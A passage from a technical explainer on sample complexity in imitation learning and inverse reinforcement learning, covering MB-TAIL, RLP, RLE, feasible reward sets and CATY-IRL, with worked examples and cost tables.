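The learner splits the demonstrations at random into two halves. A state is covered at a given step if some trajectory in the first half visits it at that step. The learner copies the expert in every covered state, so the two behave identically until an episode reaches an uncovered state. The learner therefore only has to match the expert's visits in episodes that have already reached an uncovered state, and it estimates these visits by counting them in the second half of the demonstrations. It can't use the first half for this because those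 trajectories contain only covered states by definition, so the count would always be zero.

This leaves few trajectories to count. If the expert visits a state with probability d at a given step, the m/2 trajectories in the first half all miss it with probability (1 − d)^(m/2). The state therefore adds d(1 − d)^(m/2) to the expected probability of meeting an uncovered state. This product is always below 1/m, because the first half almost certainly covers common states and the expert seldom visits rare ones. Over all S states and H steps, the expert meets an uncovered state in at most a fraction SH/m of its episodes on average.

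The counting error at each step shrinks accordingly, from √(S/m) to about

√(S/m) × √(SH/m) = S√H / m.

Over H steps the error adds up to H^(3/2)S/m, so the learner needs about H^(3/2)S/ε expert trajectories to bring it down to ε. The error falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m because more demonstrations both reduce the share of episodes the learner must count and make the count more accurate.

MIMIC-MD has to minimise an expression containing polynomials of degree H, which in general cannot be done in polynomial time. *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) describes a later version that uses linear programming and runs in polynomial time, but needs memory of order S²A²H². The paper's own algorithm, TAIL, calculates the expert's visits in covered episodes exactly from the known transitions and adds the counted visits for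 the other episodes. It then searches all policies for the best match, including those that don't copy the expert in covered states. TAIL needs as many demonstrations as MIMIC-MD, but its memory is only of order SAH. With 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, that means storing 2,000 numbers instead of four million.

### MB-TAIL: letting a clone stand in for the expert

A learner that has to explore cannot calculate the expert's visits exactly, even in covered episodes, because it doesn't know the true transitions. Rajaraman and colleagues noted that their approach tolerates a transition model with small errors, but they did not say how to obtain one. Xu and colleagues combine the new estimate with reward-free exploration in an algorithm called MB-TAIL (model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning):

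1. Run RF-Express to collect n episodes, and estimate P̂.
2. Split the expert's demonstrations at random into two halves.
3. Build a clone that copies the expert in covered states and acts at random elsewhere. Run it for n′ further episodes.
4. For each state, action and step, add two fractions. One is the fraction of the clone's episodes that pass through it having met only covered states so far. The other is the fraction of the second half of the demonstrations that pass through it after meeting an uncovered state.
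5. Take the sums as d̃, and find the policy that best matches them in P̂.

The clone is useful because its episodes are indistinguishable from the expert's until it reaches an uncovered state. Suppose that episodes start at a north gate nine times out of ten and at a south gate otherwise, and that the first half of the demonstrations covers everything that can follow a north start but includes no south starts. The learner can then run the clone ten thousand times to find out where the expert goes from the north gate. For the south gate, it relies on the few demonstrations in the second half that start there.

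The clone's n′ episodes give the usual counting error of about H√(S/n′), so the learner needs n′ to be about H²S/ε². Plain counting needs the same number of episodes, but from the expert instead of the learner. The clone's episodes don't explore, since the learner is only measuring where a fixed policy goes.

Uniform policy evaluation doesn't directly support calculating the clone's visits from P̂ instead of running the clone. It concerns rewards that depend on the current state, action and step, whereas step 4 also depends on whether the episode has met an uncovered state before. In any case, running the clone takes about HSA times fewer episodes than the exploration.

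The two fractions come from different sets of episodes, so their total over all states and actions at each step may be, say, 0.98 or 1.03 instead of exactly 1. The standard inequality for estimating a probability distribution therefore doesn't apply, and Xu and colleagues bound the error for each state separately. Proposition 1 still holds because its proof doesn't require d̃ to be a probability distribution.

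### Finding the best match with a changing reward

Step 5 is a problem of pure computation. The reward w from the proof helps here too. The distance between d̃ and a policy's visits is equal to the largest difference in value that any reward between −1 and 1 can produce between them. The learner therefore looks for the policy π that solves

min over π of max over w of Σ wₕ(s, a) · [d̃ₕ(s, a) − d̂ₕ(s, a | π)].

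This is why such methods go by the name of adversarial imitation learning: the reward acts as an opponent that always picks out the apprentice's worst shortcomings. The expression is linear in w and in the policy's visits, so the minimax theorem allows the learner to swap the order and search over rewards first. It does so in a loop:

1. Compute the optimal policy in P̂ for the current reward w.
2. Calculate how often this policy visits each state and action in P̂.
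3. Raise w wherever d̃ is higher than these visits and lower it wherever d̃ is lower, keeping every reward between −1 and 1.
4. After T passes, average the visitation distributions of all T policies. In each state, the final policy takes each action in proportion to its average visits.

The final policy reproduces the average visits of the policies from the loop exactly in P̂. No single policy from the loop would be enough, because each one responds only to the reward of its own pass. The learner may go to the orchard in every episode under one reward and to the thicket under the next. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state would not reproduce the average visits, because some of the policies reach a state far more often than others.

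If the learner solves each planning problem exactly, the loop's error after T passes is at most 2H√(2SA/T), so guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes on the order of H²SA/ε² passes. The loop closely resembles Abbeel and Ng's. In both, each new reward depends on the earlier passes, so the learner needs a model that works for every reward.

### What the guarantee costs

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, MB-TAIL has an imitation gap of at most ε. They assume a deterministic expert, episodes of at least five steps and ε below 1. The table shows how much data each part needs, ignoring constants and logarithms, with an example for 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1.

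| Part of MB-TAIL | Order of cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | H^(3/2)S/ε expert trajectories | 18,000 |
| Exploration with RF-Express | H³S²A/ε² episodes | 1.6 billion |
| Running the clone | H²S/ε² episodes | 800,000 |
| Matching | H²SA/ε² planning problems | 4 million |

With plain counting, the same example would need 800,000 expert trajectories instead of 18,000. Nearly all of the interaction complexity comes from the exploration.

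The constants behind these figures depend on how the proof divides the allowed error. The supplementary material sets ε_RFE and ε_EST to ε/16 each and ε_OPT to 3ε/4, which makes the bound in Proposition 1 exactly ε. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so exploring to within ε/16 takes 256 times as many episodes as exploring to within ε. Planning inside the model takes only computer time, so it would make more sense to allow almost no error in the optimisation. The other two errors could then be close to ε/4, and exploration would need about a sixteenth as many episodes as it does at ε/16.

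The number of demonstrations can't be reduced much. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that even a learner who knows the transitions needs on the order of SH/ε demonstrations in the worst case, and Xu and colleagues cite a later lower bound of order H^(3/2)/ε. MB-TAIL therefore has the best possible dependence on H and ε, although neither lower bound contains both H^(3/2) and S.

The saving depends on the expert being deterministic. If the expert randomises, one visit to a state no longer reveals the expert's policy there, and the guarantee that Rajaraman and colleagues give for such experts is no better with known transitions than without them. Proposition 1 still holds, so the learner can use plain counting instead.

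### A test on Reset Cliff

Xu and colleagues tested MB-TAIL on a problem called Reset Cliff, which has 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode. Nineteen of the states are safe. In a safe state, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and moves the learner to a random safe state. The other four actions give no reward and move the learner to the twentieth state, where it stays without reward until the episode ends.

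The problem is hard for an apprentice that only copies the expert. Eighteen of the safe states are rare. With 100 demonstrations, the design gives each of them a probability of 1 in 100 at every step, so the probability that the demonstrations all miss a given rare state at a given step is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In about one step out of fifteen, the apprentice meets a state it has never seen, where four of its five actions are fatal. Over 20 steps, it falls in about two episodes out of three.

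Xu and colleagues compared MB-TAIL with four other methods. They gave every method 100 expert trajectories and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and up to 2,000 episodes of interaction. Three of the other methods learned from the demonstrations alone: behavioural cloning, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and a game-theoretic relative of it called GTAL. The fourth, online apprenticeship learning (OAL), is an interleaved method. MB-TAIL had a smaller imitation gap than OAL for the same number of episodes, and a smaller gap than GTAL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm once it had run more than 500 episodes. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues report that it outperformed all four methods beyond 500 episodes.

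This is good evidence that a learned model helps on this kind of problem. Both GTAL and the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng also match the expert's visits, but they estimate the transitions from the demonstrations, which never show what happens after a wrong action. A learner with a good model can work out the right action even in a safe state that no demonstration visited, because the demonstrations show the expert in safe states at every later step, and in the model only one action keeps the learner in safe states.

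For the same reason, Reset Cliff is a poor test of the improved estimate of the expert's visits. Xu and colleagues proved in 2022 that on a class of problems like this one, plain counting already keeps the imitation gap below a constant however long the episode is, if the learner knows the transitions. In their 20-state example with two actions, a single demonstration and episodes of 1,000 steps, behavioural cloning fell short of the expert by 998.87 on average, and matching with plain counting by 0.71. The improved estimate should matter most on problems where the states are not connected. On one such problem in Xu and colleagues' 2021 experiments, plain counting did as badly as its worst-case bound allows. They concluded that the hardest problems for cloning and for matching are different, so comparing the two worst-case bounds does not show which method will do better on a given task.

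The comparison with OAL is harder to interpret, because OAL differs from MB-TAIL in both how it explores and how it estimates the expert's visits. Xu and colleagues also found OAL's theoretical exploration bonus too large to be practical and replaced it with one about 180 times smaller, and a bonus of a different size might have changed the result.

The experiment was also far too short for the theory to apply. Even for ε = 1, the bound on exploration is about 16 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. MB-TAIL explored for at most 1,600, since it used a fifth of its episodes to run the clone. After that many episodes, the RF-Express bonus given in the supplementary material is still nearly forty times its upper limit of H, even for the most frequently visited state and action, so every action would look equally uncertain throughout the run. Either the experiment used a smaller bonus,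 as it did for OAL, or RF-Express had nothing to guide its exploration.

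## How does a reward learner recover all the rewards that explain the expert?

An apprentice only has to match the expert's visits, while a reward learner has to find the whole feasible reward set. This set is infinite, so no algorithm can list its members, but a formula can produce them. The formula contains the transition model, so the learner has to explore.

### A formula for the feasible reward set

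Let Vₕ(s) be the total reward that the expert collects on average from state s and step h onward, under some reward r. A learner who takes action a there and then follows the expert earns

rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. The expert's policy is optimal if no action, in any state at any step, earns more than Vₕ(s). Every action that the expert takes must then earn exactly Vₕ(s), because the expert's average could not otherwise reach it. Any other action may fall short by some amount gₕ(s, a) ≥ 0. (The papers write A for this shortfall, but here A is the number of actions.) Writing PV′ for the sum and solving for the reward gives

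- r = V − PV′ for actions that the expert takes, and
- r = V − PV′ − g for actions that it never takes.

Conversely, the formula gives a feasible reward r for any values of V that are zero after the last step and any shortfalls g that are not negative. Backward induction from the last step shows that each of the expert's actions earns exactly V and no other action earns more, so the expert's policy is optimal. The formula therefore produces all the feasible rewards and no others. Metelli and colleagues state the formula in this form. Lemma 4 of Lindner and colleagues' paper has a plus sign before the transition term, but the derivation shows that it must be a minus.

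The formula uses only one fact about the expert, which is the set of actions it ever takes. An action taken 1% of the time counts the same as one taken 99% of the time, because an optimal policy takes only optimal actions.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then V lies between −(H − h + 1) and H − h + 1, and g is at most twice that limit. Zhao and colleagues and Metelli and colleagues both omit the factor of two. It is needed at the last step, for example, where the limit on V is 1 but the shortfall is 2 if the expert's action earns 1 and another action earns −1. This error affects only constants. Values of V and g within the limits can produce rewards well outside the range from −1 to 1. The learner can divide such a reward by a constant, which leaves the expert's policy optimal.

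### From a transition error to a reward error

Suppose a hiker starts every episode in a valley and has two steps. At step 1, climbing takes the hiker to the summit with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves them in the valley, while resting always leaves them there. At step 2, every action earns 1 on the summit and 0 in the valley, so V₂(summit) = 1 and V₂(valley) = 0. The expert climbs at step 1.

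If V₁ = 1 for the valley and the shortfall for resting is 0.05, the formula gives a step-1 reward of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for climbing and 1 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.95 for resting. The expert is then right to climb, since the total reward is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 for climbing and 0.95 for resting.

A learner that estimates that climbing succeeds nine times in ten computes a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for climbing instead. With the true probabilities, climbing earns 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which is less than resting. The learner's set therefore includes a reward under which the expert is making a mistake.

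For the same V and g, the reward r̂ that the learner computes from its model P̂ differs from the true one by

r̂ₕ(s, a) − rₕ(s, a) = Σ [Pₕ(s′ | s, a) − P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a)] · Vₕ₊₁(s′).

The values of the next states multiply the error in the probabilities. If the summit gave a reward of 1 at each of fifty remaining steps instead of at only one, the same error of 0.1 would change the reward for climbing by 5.

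Metelli and colleagues turn this into a distance between sets of rewards, called the Hausdorff distance. For each reward in either set, they take the distance to the closest reward in the other set, and the largest of these is the distance between the sets. Let ρ be the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of (H − h + 1) times the total error in the transition probabilities. If the learner knows which actions the expert takes, rebuilding a reward with P̂ in place of P changes each entry by at most ρ. The result may fall outside the range from −1 to 1, but dividing it by 1 + ρ brings it back. The rescaled reward is within 2ρ/(1 + ρ) of the original, which is the bound they prove. As the model improves, the estimated set approaches the true one.

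This no longer holds if the learner allows only rewards of a special kind, such as the rewards that depend on the state alone, which many older methods assume. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state with probability 0.51 and to a bad state otherwise, while the only other action leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert is then optimal only if the good state's reward is at least as high as the bad one's. A learner that estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51 infers the opposite. The true set contains a reward of 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one, and the closest reward in the learner's set gives 0 to both. The distance between them is 1 however small the estimation error is, as long as the estimate falls on the wrong side of 0.5.

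A learner whose rewards may also depend on the action can fix this by adding 0.02 to the reward for the expert's action. This example is adapted from Metelli and colleagues, who found the same kind of jump for rewards that must be the same at every step. The jump also occurs for rewards that must make the expert's action better than all others by a fixed margin, and in that case the estimated set can be empty.

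### RLP: rewards that err on the low side

Zhao and colleagues give two algorithms. The first, RLP (reward learning with pessimism), works from a fixed dataset and does no exploring of its own. The dataset holds K episodes from some policy. At every state along the way, the expert either names an action it would take or says whether the action just taken is one that it would ever take. RLP then does the following:

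1. Estimate P̂ by counting transitions, and list the actions that the expert has been seen to take in each state at each step.
2. For each state, action, step and choice of V, calculate a penalty b large enough to cover the possible error in P̂V′.
3. For any V and g, return the reward V − P̂V′ − b, and subtract g as well if the action is not on the expert's list.

The output is a procedure that converts each choice of V and g into a reward. After n visits to a state and action, the penalty is roughly √(v · log N / n) + H · log N / n, where v is the variance of the next state's value. This variance is small when the likely next states have similar values, even if the learner can't predict which one will follow. N measures how many different functions V the learner is meant to cover. For a short list chosen in advance, N is the list's length. For all possible V, log N is about S, up to a logarithmic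 term. Reward-free exploration has the same extra factor of S.

With high probability, the estimated reward never exceeds the true reward for the same V and g. The penalty ensures this despite errors in the estimated transitions. The learner can also miss an action that the expert sometimes takes. It then subtracts g where it should not, which also makes the estimate too low. It cannot mistakenly include an action that the expert never takes, because it includes only actions it has seen the expert take.

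A planner needs this one-sided error when the data cover only some policies. Suppose the expert in the valley rests at step 1, with V₁ = 1 and a shortfall of 0.7 for climbing. The reward is then 1 for resting and 1 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −0.5 for climbing, so the total for climbing is only 0.3. Suppose also that the dataset contains a single attempt to climb, which failed. Without a penalty, the learner concludes that climbing never succeeds and computes a reward of 1 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.3 for it. A planner that uses this reward in the real valley expects 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 from climbing, more than the 1 from resting, so it climbs and gets 0.7 less than the expert. The estimated reward was exact for the expert's actions but wrong for climbing, which the data hardly covered. A penalty of at least 0.8 would have lowered the reward for climbing to −0.5 or below, and the planner would have rested.

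The general proof takes one line. Let π be the best policy for the true reward r, and suppose that the estimate r̂ gets the value of this one policy right to within ε. Let π̂ be the best policy for r̂. Then

V(π̂, r) ≥ V(π̂, r̂) ≥ V(π, r̂) ≥ V(π, r) − ε.

The first inequality holds because r̂ never exceeds r, the second because π̂ is the best policy for r̂, and the third by the accuracy assumption. The planner therefore loses at most ε, even though nobody has checked how accurate r̂ is for π̂.

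Pessimism makes the recovered rewards harder to interpret. A low reward may mean that the expert has reason to avoid an action, or only that the data contain few examples of it. The penalty can also make the expert's policy slightly worse than another policy under r̂, so the recovered rewards approximate feasible ones, and none of them may be exactly feasible.

RLP needs about H⁴SC · log N/ε² episodes to achieve error ε for a chosen policy. C measures how well the data cover that policy. It is the ratio of the policy's visit probability to the data's, summed over all states, actions and steps, then divided by HS. If the chosen policy is a deterministic expert's and the data are that expert's trajectories, C is at most 1. In that case, the bound improves to H³S · log N/ε² for rewards between −1 and 1.

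### RLE: explore first, then call RLP

A learner who can act in the environment does not have to accept whatever coverage a dataset happens to have. The second algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, RLE (reward learning with exploration), is a two-stage method:

1. Explore without a reward, using the method of Li and colleagues, and compute a mixture of policies that covers the environment well.
2. Run this mixture for K episodes, and record the transitions and the expert's answer at every state visited.
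3. Trim the data. For each state, action and step, keep no more transitions than a cautious forecast based on the first exploration phase.
4. Run RLP on the remaining data.

Trimming simplifies the statistics. How often an episode visits a state depends on what happened earlier in it, so the number of visits and the recorded transitions are not independent. But the forecast comes from the earlier exploration phase, so the proof can treat the transitions the learner keeps as independent draws.

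With the mixture from step 1, the coverage measure C is of order A for every policy at once. RLE therefore needs

Õ( H⁴SA · log N / ε² )

episodes, which is about H⁴S²A/ε² when the learner wants all feasible rewards. A smaller term, H²SA/(Δε), applies if the expert names its actions instead of answering yes or no. Here Δ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action that it takes at all. An expert who takes some action once in a thousand visits will usually not name it until the learner has asked about a thousand times.

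The guarantee is stronger than RLP's because it covers the value of every policy, including the value remaining after each step. The penalty is then no longer essential for planning because, as with uniform policy evaluation, the best policy for r̂ loses at most 2ε under r, whether the estimated rewards are too high or too low.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee for all feasible rewards needs at least

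Ω( H³SA · min(S, A) / ε² )

episodes in the worst case. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, the upper bound is 40 times the lower one, ignoring constants and logarithms. One factor of 10 comes from H, and the remaining factor of 4 from having 20 states but only 5 actions. They attribute the min(S, A) in a similar bound for RLP to technicalities in the construction of the hard problems, and leave open whether S could replace it.

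### How small ε has to be

The upper bound comes with a condition. Zhao and colleagues prove it only for

ε ≤ H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶.

For H = 10, S = 20 and A = 5, the right-hand side is 10⁻⁹ × 100⁻⁶ = 10⁻²¹. The total reward in an episode can be as high as 10, so nobody needs an accuracy of 10⁻²¹. Reaching it would take about 2 × 10⁴⁹ episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The rate H⁴S²A/ε² describes how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero, but gives no usable estimate for an accuracy such as 0.1.

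The reason is the first exploration phase, which takes about √(H¹¹S⁷A⁷K) episodes. The headline bound omits this term because K eventually becomes much larger. In the example with ε = 0.1, the headline bound gives two billion episodes, but at that K the first phase alone would take about 10¹⁷. K exceeds the length of the first phase only above about 10²⁵ episodes, where ε is about 10⁻⁹. The stated condition is therefore stricter than this comparison requires, but even the milder one rules out any practical accuracy.

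Uniform policy evaluation offers a way around the problem. Suppose that the learner knows which actions the expert takes, and that it has explored with a method such as RF-Express. For any V, consider the auxiliary reward w = V − P̂V′, with no shortfall for any action. In the model P̂, every policy earns exactly V₁ at the starting state under w, because the value subtracted at one step cancels the value added at the next. In the true environment, the same policy earns

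V(π, w) = V₁ + V(π, r̂) − V(π, r).

The error in the recovered reward is thus exactly P̂'s error in evaluating π under w. Entries of w can be almost as large as 2H, so the model must predict values to within ε/(2H) for rewards between −1 and 1. RF-Express provides this after about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. This is H times the rate for RLE, but it does not require a tiny ε. In the example with ε = 0.1, it still comes to about 20 billion episodes, again without constants and logarithms, which is a very large number for so small a problem.

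### Answers about places the expert never goes

RLE also needs the expert's answers in states that the expert may never visit, and demonstrations cannot replace them. It needs these answers because the definition of the feasible set requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state at every step, even in states the policy never reaches. Zhao and colleagues note that this is stricter than the usual definition of an optimal policy, although it is common in inverse reinforcement learning. The expert must therefore have a good answer everywhere, but a skilled pilot may only be able to guess how to recover from a position that skilled pilots never get into. If the guess is wrong, the pilot's true reward is not in the feasible set, and the learner will recover the wrong set however much data it collects.

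The learner needs fewer answers from the expert than RLE records. RLE records one at every state of every episode, but a deterministic expert always gives the same answer in the same state at the same step, so a learner that saves the answers needs at most SH of them, or 200 in the example. If the expert randomises and the learner asks yes-or-no questions, the maximum is SAH, or 1,000. The learner's own episodes then account for nearly all of the work.

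### How much does a simulator save?

Metelli and colleagues analyse a uniform sampling algorithm that uses a generative model, or simulator, to sample one transition for every state, action and step in each round. After n rounds, the error in each entry of the reward is at most of order H√((S + log(1/δ))/n). The algorithm stops when this bound falls below ε, which takes about H²(S + log(1/δ))/ε² rounds. Each round uses HSA samples, which gives their bound of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² transitions.

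| Algorithm | Access | Main term for all feasible rewards | What ε measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | Fixed dataset with expert answers | H⁴S²C/ε² episodes | Value of one chosen policy |
| RLE | Own episodes with expert answers | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes | Value of every policy |
| Uniform sampling | Generative model | H³S²A/ε² transitions | Each entry of the reward |

The methods in the last two rows need about the same number of transitions when held to the same total error. RLE needs about H⁵S²A/ε² transitions. The errors in the last row are for single entries of the reward, and up to H of them can add up in one episode. To keep the total below ε, uniform sampling has to bring each error below ε/H, which multiplies the number of transitions it needs by H² and also gives H⁵S²A/ε².

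By this calculation, having to reach states by acting adds nothing to the leading term. But with a simulator, uniform sampling works for any ε and needs no first phase. It also recovers the reward accurately in every state, while RLE may be badly wrong in states that no policy can reach with reasonable probability. Metelli and colleagues point out that a learner without a simulator must accept this and weight its errors by how often policies visit each state.

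### Using the rewards in a changed environment

Errors in rarely reached states become important if the environment changes. Suppose a landslide in the valley reduces the probability of a successful climb from 0.8 to 0.5. A learner that has only copied the expert will keep climbing, but one that has the reward from the first example can plan again. Climbing now earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and resting earns 0.95, so this learner rests.

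Zhao and colleagues prove when such a plan is reliable. The new environment must have the same states and actions, but its transitions may differ. Take a policy that is nearly optimal in the new environment. Compare how often it visits each state and action there with how often a suitably chosen policy could visit them in the old environment, and let C′ be the largest ratio. RLE then needs about

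HSA · C′ · (C′ + H³ · log N) / ε²

episodes in the old environment, under the same condition on ε. With C′ = 1, this is the ordinary bound. If a new bridge leads the hiker in every episode to a place that was previously reachable in only one episode out of a thousand, C′ is at least 1,000, and the learner needs at least about a thousand times as many episodes. If the place was unreachable before, there is no guarantee at all, because the learner had no way to find out what its reward should be.

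The guarantee applies to each choice of V and g separately, but it does not identify the right choice. If the shortfall for resting were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the reward for resting would be 0.5, and the hiker should keep climbing after the landslide. Both rewards explain the expert's behaviour before the landslide equally well. Recovering the whole feasible set keeps both rewards, but someone still has to choose between them or find a plan that does well under both.

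### When no demonstrator is optimal

All of these results assume that the expert is optimal under its own reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this with a weaker assumption. They consider several imperfect demonstrators, and for each one they assume a known limit on how far its policy falls short of the best possible value. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit:

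max over π of V(π, r) − V(πₖ, r) ≤ εₖ for each demonstrator k.

The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so each comparison between the expert and a competing policy gives a linear constraint on the reward, and a linear program can search the set of rewards that explain the expert. Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set can only shrink. The exact constraints contain the transition probabilities, which a learner could estimate by reward-free exploration.

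Two of their theorems bound how suboptimal the true reward's best policy can be under any reward that remains in the set. One applies if some weighted combination of the demonstrators visits states about as often as that policy does. The other applies if, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator would exceed its limit under that reward. The demonstrators then rule out these rewards together, even if none of them is close to optimal.

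Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and contributed 100 trajectories. From the feasible set, the learner chose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperformed a baseline policy. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy's value under the recovered reward was on average 0.389 below the best possible. With 20 demonstrators, this shortfall was 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, which tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. When the demonstrators became better as well as more numerous, the shortfall fell to 0.330 for the maximum-entropy method and 0.002 for the feasible-set method.

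They also trained a reward model based on a small language model, with five demonstrators who were each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one in 75% of cases, up from 64% with one. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The method depends on the limits εₖ, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward and one that is too high excludes very little. In the grid experiment, Kim and colleagues set every limit to 0.1. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous values and lowering them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs on validation data.

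## Can candidate rewards be tested one at a time instead?

A learner that recovers the whole feasible set ends up with a formula for infinitely many rewards. But often the question is narrower, such as whether a reward an engineer has written for driving fits what a skilled driver does. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, the published version of a 2024 paper by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, proposes a learner that scores each candidate reward by how badly it explains the expert and accepts those with scores below a threshold.

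### Scoring a reward by the expert's shortfall

Let J\*(r) be the value of the best policy under a reward r, and Jᴱ(r) the value of the expert's policy under the same reward. The score is

J\*(r) − Jᴱ(r),

which is how much the expert would lose per episode if r were its true reward. Lazzati and colleagues call this quantity "(non)compatibility", since a lower score means a better fit. A score of 0 means that the expert is optimal under r. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the score is at most 2H.

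In their example, an expert chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a vegetable soup. She likes the muffin slightly more than the cake and hates the soup, so she eats the muffin. The table gives her true reward and three candidate rewards.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
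| Soup lover | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under the near-miss reward, the cake is the best choice, and the expert loses 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 by eating the muffin. Under the reversed reward, she loses 1 − (−1) = 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although mistaking the near miss for the true reward would do little harm.

The score also changes only slightly when the learner's model is slightly wrong. In the earlier example, the expert's action leads to a good state with probability 0.51, and the only other action leads there with probability 0.5. If the candidate reward is 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one, the expert's action earns 0.02 on average and the other action earns 0, so the score is 0. When rewards may depend only on the state, a learner that estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51 drops this reward from its feasible set. The same mistake lowers its estimate of J\* from 0.02 to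 0, so the score changes by only 0.02.

Computing Jᴱ requires only the states that the expert visits, so a learner that only scores rewards can work from an ordinary set of demonstrations. It does not need answers about unvisited states, as RLE does.

### What a low score leaves open

The soup lover in the table has the same score as the near miss but describes the expert much less accurately. If the bakery runs out of muffins, the best choice is the cake under the near miss and the soup under the soup lover, but the expert likes the soup 1.99 less than the cake. The demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rewards because they show only that the expert eats muffins. The feasible set has the same weakness, since it contains, for example, a reward of 1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 0.9 for the soup.

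A low score therefore does not guarantee that a reward is safe to give to a planner. A planner given the soup lover reward chooses the soup even when there are muffins, and earns −1 under the true reward instead of 1. Even a score of 0 is not enough, since the reward that is zero everywhere has that score and allows any behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that optimising a learned reward is safe only if all its near-optimal policies visit states and actions about as often as the expert does.

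The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the reversed reward by 0.001 doesn't change how it ranks policies, but reduces its score from 2 to 0.002. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if all the candidates use the same scale. Lazzati and colleagues considered the ratio Jᴱ/J\* instead, which doesn't change when all rewards double but does change when a constant is added to each of them. They prove that no useful measure based only on J\* and Jᴱ can stay the same under both changes, but a measure that also uses the value of the worst policy can. Dividing the score by the difference between the best and worst values gives 0.005 for the near miss and 1 for the reversed reward, whatever the scale. However, when this difference is small, the division magnifies any error in the estimated score.

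### CATY-IRL: explore first, then score

The algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues, CATY-IRL (from "compatibility"), is a two-stage method. For a learner that wants to be able to test any reward, it works as follows:

1. Explore with RF-Express, without looking at the demonstrations, and estimate the transition model P̂.
2. Take a candidate reward r. Compute the value of the best policy for r in P̂, and use it as the estimate of J\*(r).
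3. Add up the reward r along each demonstration, and use the average total as the estimate of Jᴱ(r).
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first, and accept r if the difference is at most the threshold.

The learner repeats steps 2 to 4 for each new candidate without returning to the environment.

Suppose the expert at the fork always takes the meadow path, and the candidate reward values the carrot at only 0.05. The cliff path then earns 0.2 and the meadow path 0.145, so the true score is 0.055. Suppose also that the learner found the treasure on 12% of its trips along the cliff path, instead of the true 10%, and that 88 of 100 demonstrations end at the carrot. The learner estimates J\* as 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22 and Jᴱ as 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.144, so its estimated score is 0.076. With a threshold of 0.06, it rejects a reward it should have accepted.

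Like imitation, step 2 needs a model that predicts values correctly. The faulty model in the orchard example picks the right path for every reward, but it can still get the value wrong. With a reward of 1 for each of the three steps in the orchard, it predicts a best value of 2.7 instead of 1.5. The expert's demonstrations average 1.5, so an optimal expert would appear to fall short by 1.2. Lazzati and colleagues note that exploration algorithms formally return only a policy, not its value, but that RF-Express computes a suitable estimate of the value as it runs.

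The learner can also use standard optimisation methods to search a convex family of rewards for one with a low score, provided that the family excludes the zero reward. This works because the score is a convex function of the reward, since J\*(r) is the largest of a set of linear functions of r, one for each policy, and Jᴱ(r) is linear.

### Which rewards can the learner misclassify?

The error in the score is at most the sum of the errors in its two parts:

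|estimated score − true score| ≤ |error in J\*| + |error in Jᴱ|.

In the fork example, the estimate of J\* was too high by 0.02 and the estimate of Jᴱ was too low by 0.001, so the score was too high by 0.021. CATY-IRL collects enough data to keep each error below ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ/2. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the true one.

For J\*, this follows from uniform policy evaluation. If P̂ predicts the value of every policy to within ε/2, the highest predicted value is also within ε/2 of the highest true value.

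If the learner accepts rewards with estimated scores up to a threshold θ, it can misclassify only those whose true scores are within ε of θ. It can shift the threshold to choose which mistakes to risk. If it accepts estimates up to θ + ε, it never rejects a reward whose true score is θ or less, and every reward it accepts has a true score of at most θ + 2ε. If it accepts only estimates up to θ − ε, it never accepts a reward whose true score is above θ, but it may reject some with true scores between θ − 2ε and θ.

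The learner should accept every reward with an estimated score of up to ε to be sure of keeping the whole feasible set. It will then also accept some rewards with true scores of up to 2ε, so distinguishing the expert's true reward from the near miss, for example, requires an ε below 0.005.

### How much data the test needs

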